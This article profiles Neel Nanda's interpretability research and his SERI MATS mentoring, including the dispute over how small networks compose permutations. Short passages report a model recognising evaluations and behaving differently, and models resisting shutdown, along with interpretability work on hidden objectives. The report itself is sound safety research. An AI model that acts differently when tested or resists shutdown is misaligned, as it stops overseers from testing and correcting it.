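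Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, describes one technical problem with autoencoders. Because training rewards having few active features, an autoencoder may learn odd ones such as "starts with E but isn't the word elephant". If the feature for "elephant" also records that the word starts with E, one active feature can replace two. The method also needed a lot of storage, with the autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models taking up 20 petabytes. By September 2025 Nanda was calling small refinements of the technique a fad that was nearly over, including those in papers he had worked on himself. If he had written a second edition of the 200 problems in 2024, it might have aged as fast as the first.

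### From complete to partial understanding

Many of the 2022 problems were based on the assumption that researchers could explain small parts of models completely and build up from there. Nanda began to grow more pessimistic about this ambition in mid-2024, according to his profile on the website of the mentoring programme MATS. His explanation a year later was that models have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of increasingly obscure rules. Researchers can ignore most of the tail for practical purposes, but not if they want a guarantee, because a dangerous behaviour might depend on the part they have not explained.

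Nanda was also impressed by what simple methods could do. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, but only because the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts that suggested a test with those on prompts that suggested a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, which made the results informative again. Nanda noted that attempts at near-complete understanding had not helped with this. This is only one case, and researchers have also succeeded with more complex tools. In a contest at Anthropic to find a model's hidden objective, for example, the teams with sparse autoencoders won.

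Nanda made the change of direction public in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave two further reasons for it: ambitious work by the team and others had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The team now starts from a safety goal, such as stopping models from recognising tests, chooses a task that can measure progress towards it today, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, when another group reported that models resisted shutdown, Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish their assigned problems. The resistance disappeared when he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more.

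Nanda's September 2025 guide for beginners reflects the same change. He tells them to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop a project unless it looks promising. He suggests newer subjects, such as models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal, but only once people move on to larger projects. He says they need not worry about whether the question is new or fashionable for their first few projects.

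## Mentoring in SERI MATS, and the papers and careers that followed

A beginner who picked a problem from Nanda's list had nobody to point out a misleading experiment or a dead end. From late 2022, Nanda gave a few newcomers this help through SERI MATS, which began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and later became MATS. The programme calls its participants scholars and helps them with housing, offices and funding. Nanda told The Inside View that many talented people wanted to do such research, and many researchers would mentor them "if someone made them".

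### Choosing scholars by watching them do research

SERI MATS listed Nanda among 17 mentors in its call for the winter 2022–23 cohort. The program planned six weeks of part-time online training, followed for some participants by two months of full-time research in Berkeley, California. A charitable fund offered $6,000 for the first part and $16,000 for the second. MATS reports 58 participants across all mentors.

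People applied to Nanda by spending about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and showing him their progress. In instructions quoted by Rocket, Gil and colleagues in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, he said he did not expect applicants to solve the problem or to have a background in the field. He later explained that he wanted the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials, though he considered his judgement of applications very noisy.

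The training month was a second, harder test. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the third cohort's training. Nanda took 30 trainees, who worked remotely from 20 November to 22 December 2023. For three weeks they watched him do research live, heard lectures, read papers together and programmed in pairs. One discussion group debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. The trainees then spent two weeks on a research sprint, also in pairs, and Nanda decided who would advance mainly on the results. Ten of the 30 went on to the research phase in Berkeley, where successful pairs continued their sprint projects. Another 14 people followed the training as auditors, knowing they could not advance.

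Two-thirds of the trainees therefore did not get through. Jay Bailey, one of those from the first cohort, soon afterwards turned Nanda's open problems into a shared spreadsheet. He wrote that the training had helped him decide whether to pursue the field, and that Nanda was clear there was "no shame" in finding it a poor fit. MATS chose which testimonials to publish, so this is poor evidence of how the typical unsuccessful trainee felt. The number of auditors is better evidence that people valued the training for its own sake.

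### Two hours a week

In mid-2023 Nanda was mentoring nine scholars at once, in the evenings after his job at Google DeepMind. He told The Inside View that he met them weekly, suggested experiments and helped when they got stuck, but that they did most of the work on their own. The interviewer had heard that one-hour calls with him tended to last two hours. Nanda was surprised that good research could come from about two hours of his time a week per project.

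Nanda thinks so little time can help because research requires two kinds of skill. People learn to write code and run experiments fairly quickly because they soon see whether something works. Learning to judge which problem to choose, when to abandon it and whether the evidence is strong enough takes much longer, because the feedback is slow and unclear. An experienced supervisor can make these judgements in minutes, and so can lend scholars this "research taste" while they develop their own. Nanda also points scholars to papers they have missed, and some benefit simply from having someone to report to. Former scholars told him that he was good at finding flaws in their work, but that he could be blunt and expected them to work independently.

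Nanda benefited from mentoring too. He said it had taught him to advise research and generate ideas for other people, and had left him much better placed to take a leading role he was then considering in DeepMind's interpretability team. He also got papers out of it and enjoyed the company. He suspected he could manage nine scholars because he was very extroverted, so other mentors may not be able to use his method with as many.

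### Do networks learn the same algorithm?

One of the earliest papers from this mentoring started with a conversation at a party. Nanda's grokking analysis had explained how networks perform modular addition, but they could also learn to combine permutations, and he did not know how they did it. Two guests, Sam Marks and Joe Benton, suspected that representation theory, a branch of mathematics, was involved, and Marks later sent him a first draft of an algorithm. Bilal Chughtai then led the project during SERI MATS 2.1, before the winter cohort. He wrote the code, ran every experiment and wrote the paper, while Nanda supervised and completed the algorithm.

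*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) investigates whether different networks learn the same solution to the same task. If they do, findings from small models are more likely to apply to large ones. Otherwise, researchers may have to interpret each important model separately, which would require more automated tools.

In the main experiment, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and performing one after another always gives a third, which the network has to name. Each permutation can be written as a 4-by-4 matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices of its inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores every candidate answer *c* by

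tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is correct, undoing it puts every object back in its place, and the trace is 4. If *c* differs from the correct answer by one swap, the trace is 2. If undoing *c* leaves every object in the wrong place, the trace is −1. The rotations in Nanda's modular addition network are a special case with 2-by-2 matrices.

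Several measurements fitted this account. Traces from the 4-by-4 matrices, together with a simpler signal for whether a permutation uses an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting the rest did not harm the network's performance. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product of the 4-by-4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

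Chughtai and colleagues then examined two network designs on seven families of tasks, with four training runs each. They concluded that all the networks used this general algorithm, but that the matrices varied from run to run, even with the same data and design. Networks did not reliably use the smallest matrices either. The answer to the question was mixed, and the researchers suggested that the field might aim for a "periodic table" of the solutions networks can learn.

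### The rebuttal

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the odd-or-even signal, they found no evidence that it multiplied matrices. They argued that its neurons instead test for simpler properties, such as whether the answer puts object 1 in position 5. In their example, each of the two inputs contributes a number between −4 and 4 to a neuron, and the numbers cancel if and only if the answer has the property. Tests for all 25 pairings of an object with a position are together enough to identify any permutation. The permutations that share such a property form a coset, which gives the account its name.

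The two accounts are hard to tell apart from a network's outputs. Suppose the network scores a candidate by counting the positions where it matches the correct answer. The correct answer scores 5, an answer one swap away scores 3, and an answer with every object misplaced scores 0. Each score is one more than the corresponding trace in the first account, so a close match between outputs and traces cannot show that the network multiplies matrices.

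Stander and colleagues looked for tests that could distinguish between the accounts. The network's neurons output zero for any negative sum, so a zero can mean either that the numbers cancel or that the sum is negative. If the network relies on cancellation, replacing this rule with the absolute value should make the neurons more reliable. When the researchers tried this on 128 trained networks, accuracy was 100 per cent and the loss fell, which the matrix account did not predict. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as the cancellation account predicts.

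The rebuttal also affects the result on universality. Stander and colleagues found that circuits that were built on the same cosets and behaved identically could look like different matrix circuits in different runs. Some of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues reported may therefore come from how they classified the circuits.

Nanda already knew of a rebuttal when he spoke to The Inside View in mid-2023, though he did not name it. He had heard it was fairly compelling but had not read it, and was leaving it to Chughtai to investigate. He said it would be "kind of embarrassing" if they had misunderstood the algorithm, but that was how science progressed. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

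Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had missed part of the structure. They found that the matrices do matter, because they shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned, much as rotating a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. To test this explanation, they used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on five objects, but not for the rest, and did so three times faster than by checking every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

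He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that each neuron in a simplified network settles on a single kind of matrix representation as training continues. This explains a pattern that both original teams had seen, but does not settle how the networks in the dispute use it. The correct explanation took several teams years to work out, even for a tiny network on a task with known answers.

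### From toy tasks to language models

Wes Gurnee, a scholar in the winter 2022–23 cohort, worked on real language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which MATS lists among that cohort's papers, he, Nanda and four colleagues studied how models represent features of their input in individual neurons. They trained probes to detect a feature, such as the language of a text, from only *k* neurons. If a probe works well with *k* = 1, that neuron closely tracks the feature, but if it takes many neurons, the model has probably spread the feature among them.

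The team tested more than 100 features in seven models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent many features in superposition, using overlapping combinations of neurons. Middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to broader features of the context. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature.

One example of superposition was the detection of two-word phrases such as "social security" and "blood pressure". No pair of words can be both phrases, so a model can use the same neurons to detect each with little risk of confusion. Nanda thought the next step was to see how many neurons one had to delete before a model could no longer detect a phrase like "social security". Gurnee later joined Nanda and two summer 2023 scholars in a study of a neuron that responds to German text.

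In *Copy Suppression* (2023), Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy, Cody Rushing and colleagues studied what one attention head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text, not just on one chosen task. They found that it mainly prevents careless repetition. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. The team estimated that this behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect.

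The finding helped explain backup heads, a puzzle from Nanda's list of problems. When a researcher deletes a head that copies a name, this head has less to suppress, and the team attributed 39 per cent of the compensation in one narrow task to it. In a follow-up listed by MATS, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda found such compensation across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied greatly between prompts. Researchers who delete a component to measure its importance therefore cannot apply a standard correction for it.

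Two other summer scholars, Curt Tigges and Oskar Hollinsworth, worked with Nanda and Atticus Geiger on how models represent positive and negative sentiment. They found that a single direction in a model's activations captured most of the sentiment. Removing this direction eliminated 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas, where the model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding words.

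### Careers, and how much credit Nanda can take

By August 2025, Nanda counted 50 junior researchers he had mentored in three years, more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at leading conferences. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the British government's AI Security Institute. These totals include several cohorts after 2023, so the first three cohorts account for only part of them.

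Conmy now leads Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team and reports to Nanda. Gurnee went on to do interpretability research at Anthropic. Both careers fit the programme's aim, but Conmy was already an accomplished researcher when he joined. When the interviewer for The Inside View mentioned an earlier paper of Conmy's, Nanda replied that it had "nothing to do with me". Conmy has told him that the mentoring still added a fair amount of value. Unlike Conmy, five of the eight scholars in Nanda's mid-2025 cohort had little or no experience in the field.

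Other mentors deserve credit for some well-known work from the same cohorts. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues wrote an influential summer 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders with Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor. Nanda was not an author. MATS lists Marius Hobbhahn, founder of Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, founder of the research group Timaeus, among its notable winter 2022–23 alumni, but does not link either to Nanda.

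Many scholars would have tried to do similar work anyway. In summer 2023, half of the scholars Rocket and colleagues surveyed said they might have done independent research without the programme, 46 per cent might have studied on their own and 41 per cent might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). All 17 who compared the programme with their alternative said they would have spent the time less usefully, nine of them somewhat less and eight much less. The following winter, 24 per cent expected that they would otherwise have done safety research without a mentor, 13 per cent that they would have done it with one, and 21 per cent that they would have had a technology job outside safety.

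These surveys cover all of MATS, not just Nanda's scholars, and people who have just finished a selective programme have reason to think well of it. The responses suggest that mentoring often improved or sped up work that scholars already wanted to do. Mentoring may also have made that work easier to publish. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60 per cent of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

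### Too much interpretability?

Nanda was mentoring nine scholars in mid-2023, a large number for such a small field. If his rough estimate that the field had 30 to 50 researchers was right, the nine were equivalent to 18 to 30 per cent of it.

MATS had a similar influence on AI safety as a whole. Rocket and colleagues compared its roughly 60 scholars per cohort with the field's 500 or so technical researchers, and worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally shift the field's direction. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, 52 per cent of the scholars' talks were about interpretability, and 37 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability specifically. The previous summer, about a fifth of projects were about mechanistic interpretability.

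The organisers called interpretability "relatively over-represented" and decided to reduce its share in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors) and control (limiting the harm that an untrustworthy system can do). They wanted to support a range of approaches so that some would still succeed if others failed, and did not claim that the interpretability research was poor. Nanda's ten scholars made up 16 per cent of the cohort, so he contributed greatly to the imbalance but was not its only cause.

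A reader had complained more broadly that work with quick, visible results was crowding out more speculative ideas in the summer cohort. Evaluations and demonstrations made up a third of its projects, and more than half when combined with mechanistic interpretability. The reader wanted both shares cut by at least half. A MATS organiser replied that research which frequently "touches reality" often had the highest expected value, and that the programme also supported several neglected approaches. He acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped the choice of mentors.

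After the winter programme, people debated where scholars should work. In a survey of 23 scholars, the three most popular employers were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. One commenter thought government institutes, independent evaluators and new organisations would often be more useful places to work. An organiser replied that many scholars worked on topics, including interpretability, whose leading teams were at the three companies. The commenter objected that MATS had selected both the mentors and the scholars, so it was partly responsible for their interests. The organisers agreed that governance needed more people and had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring, but said willing mentors were scarce.

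Nanda joined the discussion, noting his bias as a DeepMind employee. He argued that whichever company builds highly capable AI first needs an excellent safety team, and that inexperienced researchers usually learn more in an established group than by starting their own. For interpretability, he saw few alternatives besides Apollo Research and some academic labs. Another commenter was unconvinced by assurances about scholars' motives, because many of the mentors who vouched for them had chosen to work at or with the same companies.

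When a reader noticed that the next programme still had many interpretability mentors, an organiser replied that MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44 per cent of scholars' research in winter (a different measure from the count of talks) to 35 per cent in summer 2024. It would remain the largest area because it still attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors. Nanda added that readers should count scholars rather than mentors, because he alone had supervised ten.
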